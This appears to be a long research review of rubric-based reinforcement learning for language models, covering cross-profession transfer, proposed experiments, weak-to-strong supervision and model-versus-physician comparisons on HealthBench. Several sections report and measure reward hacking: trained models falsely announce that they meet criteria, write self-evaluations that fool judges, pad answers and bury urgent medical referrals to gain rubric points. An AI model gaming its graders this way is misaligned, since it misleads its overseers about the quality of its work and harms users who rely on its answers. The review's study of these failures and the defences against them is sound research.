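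Evidence from tests that use no rubric is mixed on whether rubric training also improves knowledge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training raised a small model's scores on six tests but lowered its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 2.6 points. A model twice the size dropped only 0.2 points, and the paper warns that results on single tests vary a good deal between runs. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on science rubrics raised a small model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, from 33.5% to 38.8%, a gain of about 10 of its 198 questions. Even if that gain is reliable, it would show transfer only within science, from writing explanations to choosing answers.

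*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, October 2026) is a finance study that provides less evidence about transfer than its setting suggests. The team, at the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model to reword questions so that a search program would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 reworded questions and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into one rubric with four criteria, such as whether the new wording keeps the user's meaning. A judge model applied the rubric throughout training, alongside an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

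| How the question was reworded | An answer among the top three documents |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 71.91% |
| By a model trained only on whether the search succeeded | 67.96% |
| By a model trained on a more detailed automatic score | 71.94% |
| By a model trained on that score and the experts' rubric | 74.00% |

The paper's headline gain of 6 points is the difference between the last row and the second, where training made the search worse than no rewording. The rubric added about 2 points to the best automatic score. Training and testing both used Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions, so the experiment does not show that the method works on financial documents. Bansal and colleagues say only that they expect it to extend to fields such as law and medicine.

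The experts' 100 grades produced a rubric that served a training set of 79,000 questions. It worked for so many because rewording a search is one narrow skill, and the same four criteria suit every question, whereas medical answers need criteria specific to each one. A laboratory could therefore lower the cost of coverage by using very few rubrics for some routine parts of many jobs and saving its experts for the parts that differ from case to case.

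### Habits or professions

In all these experiments, the gains outside the training field are consistent with models learning working habits, such as tracking requirements, checking results and giving specifics. These habits are useful in almost every office job, so the first few thousand tasks a laboratory buys may help far beyond their own subject. But a model needs to learn each habit only once. After that, tasks from another profession would mainly teach what is particular to that profession, and the laboratory would have to pay for each profession separately. Patel's complaint that laboratories teach professions one at a time would still apply to this profession-specific training.

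Most of the trained models were also much weaker than the ones laboratories sell, and a strong model may have less to gain from better habits. But CoreCraft found that strong models still had some bad habits in early 2026. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find every order for a product in November. It asked for at most ten results, received ten that went back only to 18 November, and treated the list as complete, though a careful office worker in any industry would have checked for more.

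Professions may share a skill deeper than good habits, such as judging which of many facts matter to a client. A model that learned this from lawyers might use it in medicine. The published results can't rule this out, because none of them separates good habits from professional judgement.

### An experiment that would tell

A laboratory could train models on some occupations and test them on others. It might choose 20 occupations in five groups, such as law, finance, medicine, engineering and administration, and have experts write 500 training tasks and 100 test tasks for each occupation. It should leave a whole group out of training at a time, because related occupations overlap. If training on accounting tasks made a model better at tax law, for example, that would be little evidence that training spreads to different kinds of work.

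For each group, the laboratory would compare four copies of the same model. One would get no training. Another would train on the group's own 2,000 tasks, and another on 2,000 tasks drawn evenly from the other four groups. The last would train on 2,000 tasks that need no professional knowledge, like those in ComplexConstraints. This copy shows how much of the gain comes from habits alone. Every trained copy would use the same amount of computing, and the share of the benefit that carries over would be:

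transfer = (score after training on the other groups − untrained score) ÷ (score after training on the group itself − untrained score)

Suppose the untrained model scores 30 on the legal tasks, the copy trained on law scores 50, and the copy trained on the other professions scores 40. Transfer is 0.5, because the other professions produced a gain of 10 points and law produced 20. If the copy trained on general instructions scores 38, habits explain 8 of those 10 points, and the other professions added only 2. If it scores 31, nearly all of the gain came from training on professional work.

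As a second check, experts could mark, before training begins, which test criteria a careful outsider could meet. In a lease review, an outsider could answer every question the client asked but would probably not notice a missing cap on liability. If a model trained only on other professions then improved on the criteria an outsider could not meet, that would be the best evidence that professional judgement carries over.

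The main comparison takes 11 training runs, because one copy trained on general instructions can serve all five groups. The runs would cost about $6 million at the $278 of compute per task in Mercor's demonstration, or $18 million if the laboratory did each one three times to check that the results weren't due to chance. Writing the 14,000 tasks would cost another $2.8 million to $28 million. These costs would be high for a university but low for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on training tasks.

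*MindTopo* (2026) used a similar design on a small scale, for puzzles about spatial relationships. The researchers trained five models, each on four kinds of puzzle, and tested each on the kind it had not seen. Transfer varied by puzzle. On a further test with three-dimensional mazes, the trained models scored 18.6% to 20.3%, about the same as the untrained model. Professional tasks have more in common with each other than these puzzles do, so training could transfer better between them, but no laboratory has published the equivalent experiment for occupations.

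A laboratory could also keep the total number of tasks fixed, draw them from 1, 4 or 16 occupations, and test on the same omitted group each time. If scores on the omitted group kept rising with variety, a broad sample of occupations might give much of the benefit of full coverage and could cost far less than $0.4 billion. If scores stopped rising after four, the laboratory would have to buy tasks for each remaining occupation or leave it uncovered.

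## Whether higher rubric scores mean better work

Most of the gains that laboratories and training-data firms report from rubric training are in rubric scores. Adding more rubrics, and more compute to train against them, therefore works only if higher scores continue to mean better work, and training itself can weaken that link. A judge model that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers can grade them fairly, but reinforcement learning makes any answer that gets undeserved credit more likely. As training continues, a larger share of the remaining gains can come from the judge's mistakes and the rubric's gaps.

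### How a worse answer earns a higher score

A model can announce that it has met a criterion without meeting it. For example, a model asked to reply entirely in lower case might do so and then add "This response uses only lowercase letters", whose capital T breaks the rule. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which proposes judges that check answers with software tools, counted such announcements in models trained with other rubric rewards. One model claimed compliance in 228 of 1,200 answers and failed 63% of the instructions about capital letters. When the researchers also accepted answers that passed without their first line, last line or bold type, the model regained 12 points of accuracy on IFEval, the simple instruction test. Only one of the trained models did this on a large scale, but Meta's AdvancedIF team had also seen models write long self-evaluations that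 fooled the judge.

A longer answer can also score higher without being better, because it has more chances to contain whatever a criterion requires and because many judges favour length for its own sake. Judges usually have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases in a judge to see when the reward and answer quality began to diverge.

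Partial credit can give a confident wrong answer a higher score than a correct one. Under the sodium bicarbonate rubric, an answer that states the formula, explains why the patient should get only part of the full dose, and then recommends 400 milliequivalents instead of about 150 earns 9 points. A one-line answer with the right dose earns 5. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI list this first among the ways a careless rubric fails as a reward.

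Rubric writers also leave things out. Suppose a lease rubric lists twelve problems a reviewer should find but has no criterion that penalises inventing one. A model that lists every problem a lease might have, including several this lease doesn't have, gets full marks, and the client has to work out which problems are real.

### Scale AI's weak and strong judges

Scale AI's *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, measures a judge's mistakes and a rubric's omissions separately. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub and were written by language models. Each run had two versions, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the stronger, more expensive gpt-oss-120B. As an independent measure, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers with the same rubrics but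 had no influence on training.

On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92% of both. During training, the team tested the model on 300 held-out questions per subject every 25 steps and looked only at criteria that the training judge had begun to pass since the last test:

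exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel models reject) ÷ (weight of all newly passed criteria)

A rate of 0.4 means that 40% of the newly gained credit is undeserved. The team treats the rate as a lower bound because credit counts as undeserved only if all three panel models reject the criterion.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
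| gpt-oss-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Training with the weak judge improved the model at first. In medicine, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. On HealthBench, the model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights, trained with the weak judge, showed the same growth in undeserved credit, so the effect is not limited to the smallest model.

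The team sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted one. For example, it might pass "asks the baby's age and temperature" for an answer that asked only the age. In about a fifth, the judge accepted an answer for being on the right topic. In others, it credited a claim that the answer only implied, or a recommendation without the required reason. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, with nearly the same mix of causes. Splitting criteria would prevent some of the first kind, but Surge AI's writers found that criteria can be split too finely.

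A laboratory might not notice the difference between the judges before training. The team compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using an F1 score averaged over passes and fails. The panel and the strong judge each scored about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The scores differed by only four to six points on ordinary answers, but undeserved credit differed several-fold once a model was training against the judge.

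Because a panel is expensive to run, the team also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were for the same model with and without the rubric. The two sets of probabilities move closer as training works. Under the weak judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use this sign to decide when to stop training.

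In this test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the medical rubric, about twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without the rubric. The model could already write most of what the criteria required, so training may largely have taught it to guess what a grader would look for. Anticipating what a patient needs is a medical skill, but a model can appear to have it by mentioning everything.

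### What a careful judge still rewards

The team then had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model, once with the rubrics and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost.

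| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only about 9% was on criteria that required the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. Rubric writers can't list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated, even when they can list the facts it needs.

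Scale AI sells rubrics, so its finding that training against them can make answers worse is more credible than a favourable one would be. But the team ran each configuration only once, language models compared the answers, and the link between the kind of criterion and the loss of quality is a correlation. Models also wrote the training rubrics, whereas physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench, where about 22% of the weight concerns errors and unwanted content. Rubrics like HealthBench's might do less damage as rewards, but the team tested the model only on HealthBench questions and did not train it on the rubrics. On those questions, the overall rating without rubrics fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

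### When points add up to a bad answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of the problem to compensation, in which a model drops critical advice in favor of lesser points. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on RubricHub's medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score on the criteria specific to each question, which is the score most papers report, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a set of consensus criteria, which clinicians wrote to check matters such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model along the way, more than half of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

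One test question was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters, roughly 1,800 words, and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including that the referral should not be buried in text.

The researchers could predict this from the rubrics alone. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than rewording an answer changed it. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward. A developer could run the same check on any set of rubrics before paying for training.

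They then changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training reward | Consensus criteria | Question-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, credited only in complete groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
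| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, so length seems to be a symptom of the problem. Changing how the criteria were converted into a reward, while keeping their wording the same, recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. Scale AI's team had blamed what the rubrics left out, which may explain some of the remaining loss. Even with rewritten groups, answers averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 before training, because adding material for each further group still earned more reward.

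The untrained model's score of 54.1 somewhat overstates its quality, because it earned that score with cautious answers that met few of the specific requirements. After training, the equivalent score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in conversation, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The writing rubrics gave almost no credit for merely mentioning a topic, which may help explain the gain, though the researchers could not fully account for it.

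All of these scores are uncertain because they come from language models, which can disagree widely. The researchers asked two models to choose between answers from before and after training, without using rubrics. In medicine, both preferred the answers from before training. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred those answers in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. Gaps in a rubric don't affect a model that judges without one, but such a model is a poor substitute for a scientist.

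### Shifting weight to criteria that can still teach

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team at Scale AI, examined how much of a rubric is useful for training. It used HealthBench's physician-written criteria and 84,403 human-written criteria for 10,000 questions about images. When an untrained model answered each question several times, between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every answer, and another 20% to 33% by none. Criteria that could not affect the advantages therefore carried between 45% and 51% of the weight, and criteria that people considered important were no more likely to separate answers than the rest.

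Their method, POW3R, adjusts the criteria's weights after each pass through the questions. It raises the weights of criteria on which the answers differed and lowers the others, keeping each weight between 0.67 and 1.5 times its original value and each category's total unchanged. On HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score rose from 28.0 to 29.6 with fixed weights and to 32.7 with POW3R. On the image questions, one model reached a given score in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps with POW3R. Yazdani and colleagues, who tested POW3R as a rival to their own method, found a smaller advantage over the ordinary weighted sum, with scores of 74.7 and 73.8.

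POW3R makes training against a rubric more efficient, but it does not protect against reward hacking and could make it worse. If a judge gives inconsistent verdicts on a vague criterion, the answers will appear to differ on it, and POW3R will give that criterion more weight. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's biases affect how POW3R assigns weight. They checked the results with a larger model from the same family as the training judge, but that model may share the training judge's biases. Scores on six outside tests of image understanding held steady or rose slightly. This is some reassurance for image questions, but the tests do not measure accuracy or padding in medical advice.

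### Experts who compared the answers blind

The studies with human experts are more encouraging. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians compared a model trained in simulated clinical encounters with its starting model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of 97 cases and the original in 10.3%. They also slightly preferred the trained model's empathy and tone, though 62% of those comparisons were ties. An automatic grader using rubrics had ranked the two models the same way.

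*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar test in which machine-learning experts judged research plans. They preferred the trained model's plans to the initial model's in 70.0% of comparisons (±5.3 points). When they graded the plans against the rubrics, the trained model met 79.8% of the criteria and the initial model 73.8%. They graded leniently, usually passing a criterion if the plan addressed it at all. A jury of strong language models agreed with the experts only weakly (Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

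That weak agreement makes the failures that language models detected less certain, but it isn't enough to dismiss them. The human studies used stronger models, and completeness is probably worth more in a research plan than in a reply to a frightened parent. Each human study compared a trained model with its starting point, so neither shows whether the experts' preference would have kept growing, or reversed, with more training. People can also favour answers that are longer and look more thorough. Still, the two studies show that rubric scores and expert opinion can rise together, which the results from Scale AI's small models had left in doubt.

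### How well the defences work

The best-measured defence is a stronger judge. In Scale AI's runs, it reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even then, the science model beat its untrained version in only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric. A stronger judge also costs more to run.

A separate monitoring judge shows when the reward has gone wrong, though it does not repair the reward. It should come from a different family of models than the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterwards, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a monitoring routine in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another family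 both grade the model on unfamiliar questions every 20 steps, and the developer watches the share of criteria that only the training judge passes.

To prevent reward hacking, Surge AI relies mainly on calibrating its criteria before training. This should remove ambiguous wording, but nobody has measured how much hacking it prevents. The firm found no systematic decline in quality in a sample of the trained model's answers. This is plausible for its tasks, because users stated most of their requirements, and an answer that meets them does most of what the users wanted. The model's gains on two tests from other teams also support the finding.

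But those tests also use rubrics, and rubric-based judges favoured Scale AI's trained model too. Surge AI's main run also used no penalties, so its reward had the same bias towards adding material. An inspection for hollow phrases and padding could easily have missed a moderate rise in factual errors. A blind comparison of the same answers by people without the rubrics would be much stronger evidence.

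Penalties address omissions, but their measured effect is small. Removing the voiding conditions from the grouped rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lowered the consensus score from 36.8 to 34.5. A rubric can penalise only faults that somebody thought of, and on HealthBench the model trained in Scale AI's study also got worse at avoiding specific forbidden content. Yazdani and colleagues gave harder criteria more influence and, without penalising length, got answers 10.6% to 47.9% shorter than those from ordinary rubric training. These answers may not be more accurate, since shortening answers hardly improved their content in the medical experiment.

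Other methods vary or revise the rubric. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random part of the criteria at every step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts, and Fan and Yoon rewrite criteria as the model finds ways around them. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a paper on reusable health rubrics, recommends regular updates to both rubrics and judges. These approaches are reasonable, but no independent study has compared them. They also affect cost, because if experts have to revise criteria whenever a model finds a loophole, a rubric can stop being useful well before the model has mastered the task.

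### Measuring whether the gains are real

A convincing test would use experts who did not write the rubrics and cannot see them. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a study of a clinical model, four physicians first chose between answers blind, and only then settled on criteria and graded answers against them, so the criteria could not influence their first impressions.

A laboratory could do this at several stages of one training run, for example by saving the model at five points and having three experts compare each saved version with the untrained model on 200 questions. At 20 minutes per comparison, this would take 1,000 hours and cost about $111,000 at Mercor's average rate, a little over a fifth of the compute cost of Mercor's legal demonstration. The experts should also count factual errors, which can be easy to miss in an impressive answer, and the laboratory should include a version of each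 answer cut to the same length.

If the experts' preference rises with the rubric score at all five points, the score still tracks quality. If their preference peaks at the third point while the score keeps climbing, the compute after that point made the model worse. Repeating the run with cheap rubrics, expensive rubrics and a stronger judge would show how much each delays the peak, if at all. Paying for better rubrics scales with compute only if they delay the peak enough to make the extra compute useful.

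Work that people already do for clients can be measured more directly. A law firm could count the changes a senior lawyer makes to a model's drafts before sending them, with drafts from before and after training presented in random order. A rubric written in advance cannot influence that count, and a long answer full of unnecessary points would raise it.

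## Whether a model can surpass the experts who wrote its rubrics

Even if a laboratory solves these problems, so that every rise in a rubric score is a real improvement, the model might stop at about the level of the people who wrote the criteria. Expert-written rubrics would then spread existing skill very widely but would not produce a better lawyer or physician than the people who wrote them, and extra compute would improve models less and less as they neared that level.

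A model could surpass an expert by meeting familiar standards more reliably, by combining what many experts know, or by discovering a method none of them would have named. Rubric training is well suited to improving reliability, fairly well suited to combining knowledge, and poorly suited to discovering new methods.

### Reliability and pooling

A physician who spends two hours writing twenty criteria for a question about fever can give it far more thought than when she answers a parent between appointments. Her reply to the parent may cover only fourteen of the twenty points, although she knows them all. A model that learned from her rubric to cover nineteen every time would write better replies than hers without any medical knowledge that she lacks.

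A rubric can combine several experts' knowledge before training begins. According to Gold, Mercor's experts consult a team of others in their field before creating their rubrics. If three experts each thought of 60% of the points that matter, and their omissions were independent, together they would think of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Colleagues with similar training tend to miss the same things, so the real gain is smaller. Training then combines knowledge across rubrics, because one model learns from all of them. For example, a patient on heart medicine who develops a rash may need both a dermatologist and a cardiologist, and the model has trained on criteria from both.

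Pooling experts' criteria works only if their standards are compatible. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody told Gold that people disagree about what is funny and that humour varies by place, so the company would need experts who know each place's tastes. A model trained on the combined criteria of comedians who disagree might write jokes that nobody finds very funny.

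### Recognising work one could not do

The best argument that a model can surpass the experts who wrote its rubrics is that judging work is often easier than doing it. A student can follow a proof that she would never have found, and an editor can recognise a good novel without being able to write one. Judging professional work also takes less time than doing it. The tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on office work, take an experienced professional seven hours on average, while other professionals compared finished versions in a little over an hour.

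A judge who looks at enough attempts can pick out one that she could not have produced. If the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the answer with the highest score is:

expected quality = average quality + ρ × σ × m

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' quality, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The value of m depends only on the number of attempts, and is about 1.77 for 16 attempts and 2.34 for 64. Suppose a model's legal memos average 50 on a scale of true quality, with a standard deviation of 10, and the lawyer who wrote the rubric would score 60.

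| Correlation between scores and quality | Best-scoring of 16 | Best-scoring of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67.7 | 73.4 |
| 0.7 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| 0.5 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| 0.3 | 55.3 | 57.0 |

A fairly poor rubric, with a correlation of 0.5, is enough to find a memo better than the lawyer's own if the model makes 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then moves the model's average towards the high-scoring answers, so the next attempts start from a higher level. Improvement slows as the answers become more alike, which lowers σ, and as the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which lowers ρ.

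This argument is stronger for judging answers than for writing rubrics. A lawyer reading a memo can recognise a good argument she hadn't thought of, but she usually writes the criteria before the model writes the memo, so they can't mention that argument. Reading some answers first helps. Surge AI's rubric writers do this, and so do the physicians described in Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, who review the model's answers, identify its typical failures and then write criteria. Alice Chiao, the physician who writes questions for Mercor, told Gold that a model sometimes gives answers she would not have thought of. She can turn a good one into a criterion for training the next model, so her standards can rise along with the model's ability. The method fails only when she can't tell whether an unfamiliar answer is good.

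Judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Checking a valuation may mean rebuilding it, and a physician can't confirm an unusual diagnosis by reading the argument for it before the deciding test result is back.

### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment

OpenAI researchers tested a simpler version of the question in 2023. Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues expected that people would one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* they used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained a model about as strong as GPT-2, from 2019, to do a task and had it label new examples, which it did with many mistakes. They then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. Their measure was how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 closed:

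share of gap recovered = (GPT-4 trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (GPT-4 trained on correct labels − weak model)

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. The share would have been 0 if it had only copied its supervisor, mistakes included. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from its pretraining text, so the labels mainly had to show it which task to do. It recovered much less of the gap at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the tested task closest to grading open-ended work.

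A rubric may work in a similar way. A large model was trained on far more medical text than any physician has read, and a rubric identifies which parts of that knowledge a good answer uses. But in the OpenAI experiment the weak model's labels were fixed before GPT-4 trained on them, whereas in reinforcement learning a model has thousands of chances to produce answers that its judge wrongly rewards. In Scale AI's runs with a weak judge, the model improved at first and then got worse.

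OpenAI disbanded the team behind the experiment in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Other researchers continued the work. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moses Charikar and colleagues (2024) proved that, in a simplified setting, a strong model improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor's labels. If roughly the same holds for rubrics, a model that learns to satisfy the rubric's author in every detail cannot do better than her. OpenAI can now compare its models directly with professionals instead of using GPT-2 to stand in for them.

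### Where the author's knowledge sets the limit

In the early 1980s, most physicians believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian physicians, found that a bacterium caused most of them and that antibiotics could cure patients. The profession took about a decade to accept this.

Suppose a specialist of that period had written a rubric for treating an ulcer. It might give 5 points for prescribing a drug that reduces acid, 3 for advice on diet and stress, and 2 for a follow-up visit, and deduct 4 for prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic. A model writes sixteen answers. Fifteen recommend the accepted treatment and score 0.8. The other recommends antibiotics and a follow-up visit, so its total is 2 − 4 = −2 points, which the usual formula raises to 0. Its normalised advantage is −3.87, the lowest possible in a group of sixteen, so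 training would push the model away from the cure as strongly as the method allows.

Most new ideas would not affect an answer's score, because the rubric would have no criterion for them. Training would make such an idea more common only if it happened to appear in answers that scored well for other reasons.

A better rubric would describe the goal and leave the method open. A criterion such as "recommends the treatment with the best evidence" would let a judge with access to medical journals reward antibiotics for ulcers once a trial had shown that they worked. This helps once somebody has published the new knowledge, but it wouldn't have helped Marshall and Warren, who had to collect the evidence themselves.

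Some of what experts know never reaches the rubric. Chiao described a "gut feeling" that comes from sitting with a patient and noticing something beyond the medical history and laboratory results. If she can't put it into words, she can't write a criterion for it. Even a perfect criterion would be of little use to the model, because it doesn't see the patient in a written conversation.

A model also stops learning from a rubric once it meets all the criteria, so the expert who wrote it has to keep finding faults in the model's best work. She can sometimes do this even when she can no longer write a better answer herself, just as a critic can spot a weak chapter without knowing how to fix it. But a model much better than her would make mistakes she could not recognise, and she might take some of its best ideas for errors.

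### What the rules of Go can certify

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Hardly any professional would have considered its 37th move in the second game. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, and a rubric written by them would probably have given it a low score. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals later came to admire the move.

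AlphaGo could learn such moves because its reward came from the rules of the game. A program counts the points at the end of each game and declares a winner, and training reinforced moves according to how often they led to wins. No one had to understand why a move like Move 37 was good. AlphaGo first learned from games between people. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

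Mathematics is similar. A proof is either valid or not, and software can check one written in a formal language, even if the idea is new. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Bogdan Grechuk is slower than ChatGPT, but he can still check and grade its solutions to the problems he writes for Surge AI.

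Professional work has outcomes too, but as Patel pointed out, they can take years to arrive and happen only once. Luck also affects them. A rubric stands in for the missing final score, but its criteria come from what people currently understand, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without relying on human understanding of the game.

A laboratory could have experts write the rubric and then adjust the weight of each criterion as outcomes come in. If patients whose doctors followed a criterion did no better than the rest, the laboratory would reduce that criterion's weight. This would correct some errors in expert opinion, but it would be much slower than learning by playing Go.

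### Physicians and models on HealthBench

Medicine has the most detailed public comparison between models and the profession that writes their criteria. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria to grade responses in 5,000 conversations. The criteria cover accuracy, communication and awareness of context, among other things.

OpenAI also tested whether physicians could write better answers than the models. Some physicians wrote answers without AI and scored far below the models. Others tried to improve the models' answers. They raised the scores of answers from September 2024 models but not of answers from April 2025 models.

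By this measure, physicians could therefore improve one generation of models' replies by editing them, but seven months later they could no longer improve the newer models' replies. But the score counted only what the criteria covered, so a physician would have gained no points for removing a confusing paragraph or correcting something that no criterion mentioned. Writing long replies to strangers in a chat window is also an unusual task for a doctor, who would normally ask a question and wait for the answer.

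The newest detailed scores for several generations of models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. They include scores on HealthBench Professional, a harder test of clinical work. OpenAI adjusts its scores for length to offset the advantage of long answers. On HealthBench, for example, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter. The table gives the adjusted scores, with raw scores in brackets.

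| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 (63.1) | 46.2 (51.0) |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 (64.2) | 39.6 (48.0) |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.8 (60.7) | 45.9 (50.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 (55.7) | 48.1 (51.9) |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 (58.4) | 51.8 (57.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 (55.6) | 60.5 (64.1) |

The adjusted HealthBench score has hardly changed since GPT-5. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a noise ceiling, where grading errors hide any remaining differences between models. If so, the physicians' criteria stopped distinguishing the best models while those models were still missing more than 40% of the points. Some of those points may be impossible to earn together, and others may be missing because the judge or the rubric's author made mistakes.

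Scores on HealthBench Professional are still rising. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Both sources give GPT-5.4 the same score, so the scales seem to match, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol about 17 points ahead of the physicians. The choice of questions probably didn't favour the models, since about a third came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and the test includes 3.5 times the normal share of the hardest conversations.

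The physicians earned fewer than half the points on criteria that other physicians wrote. Pooling explains part of this, because criteria reviewed by several doctors cover more than one doctor is likely to include. Physicians may also leave out what seems obvious to them, and a rubric gives no credit for knowledge they don't write down. A smaller comparison used 355 questions for which three doctors had each named the correct sources. The clinicians' version of ChatGPT cited those sources more often than human doctors did, which could be due to pooling, reliability or a faster search.

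OpenAI also had doctors answer typical health questions and asked a separate panel of physicians to assess those answers alongside the model's. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reports that the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model, higher on accuracy, communication and completeness across 3,500 reviewed responses. The model did better in all five categories that OpenAI measured, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*. It missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed. Every physician knows to watch for such signs and ask for missing information, so these results are good evidence of reliability.

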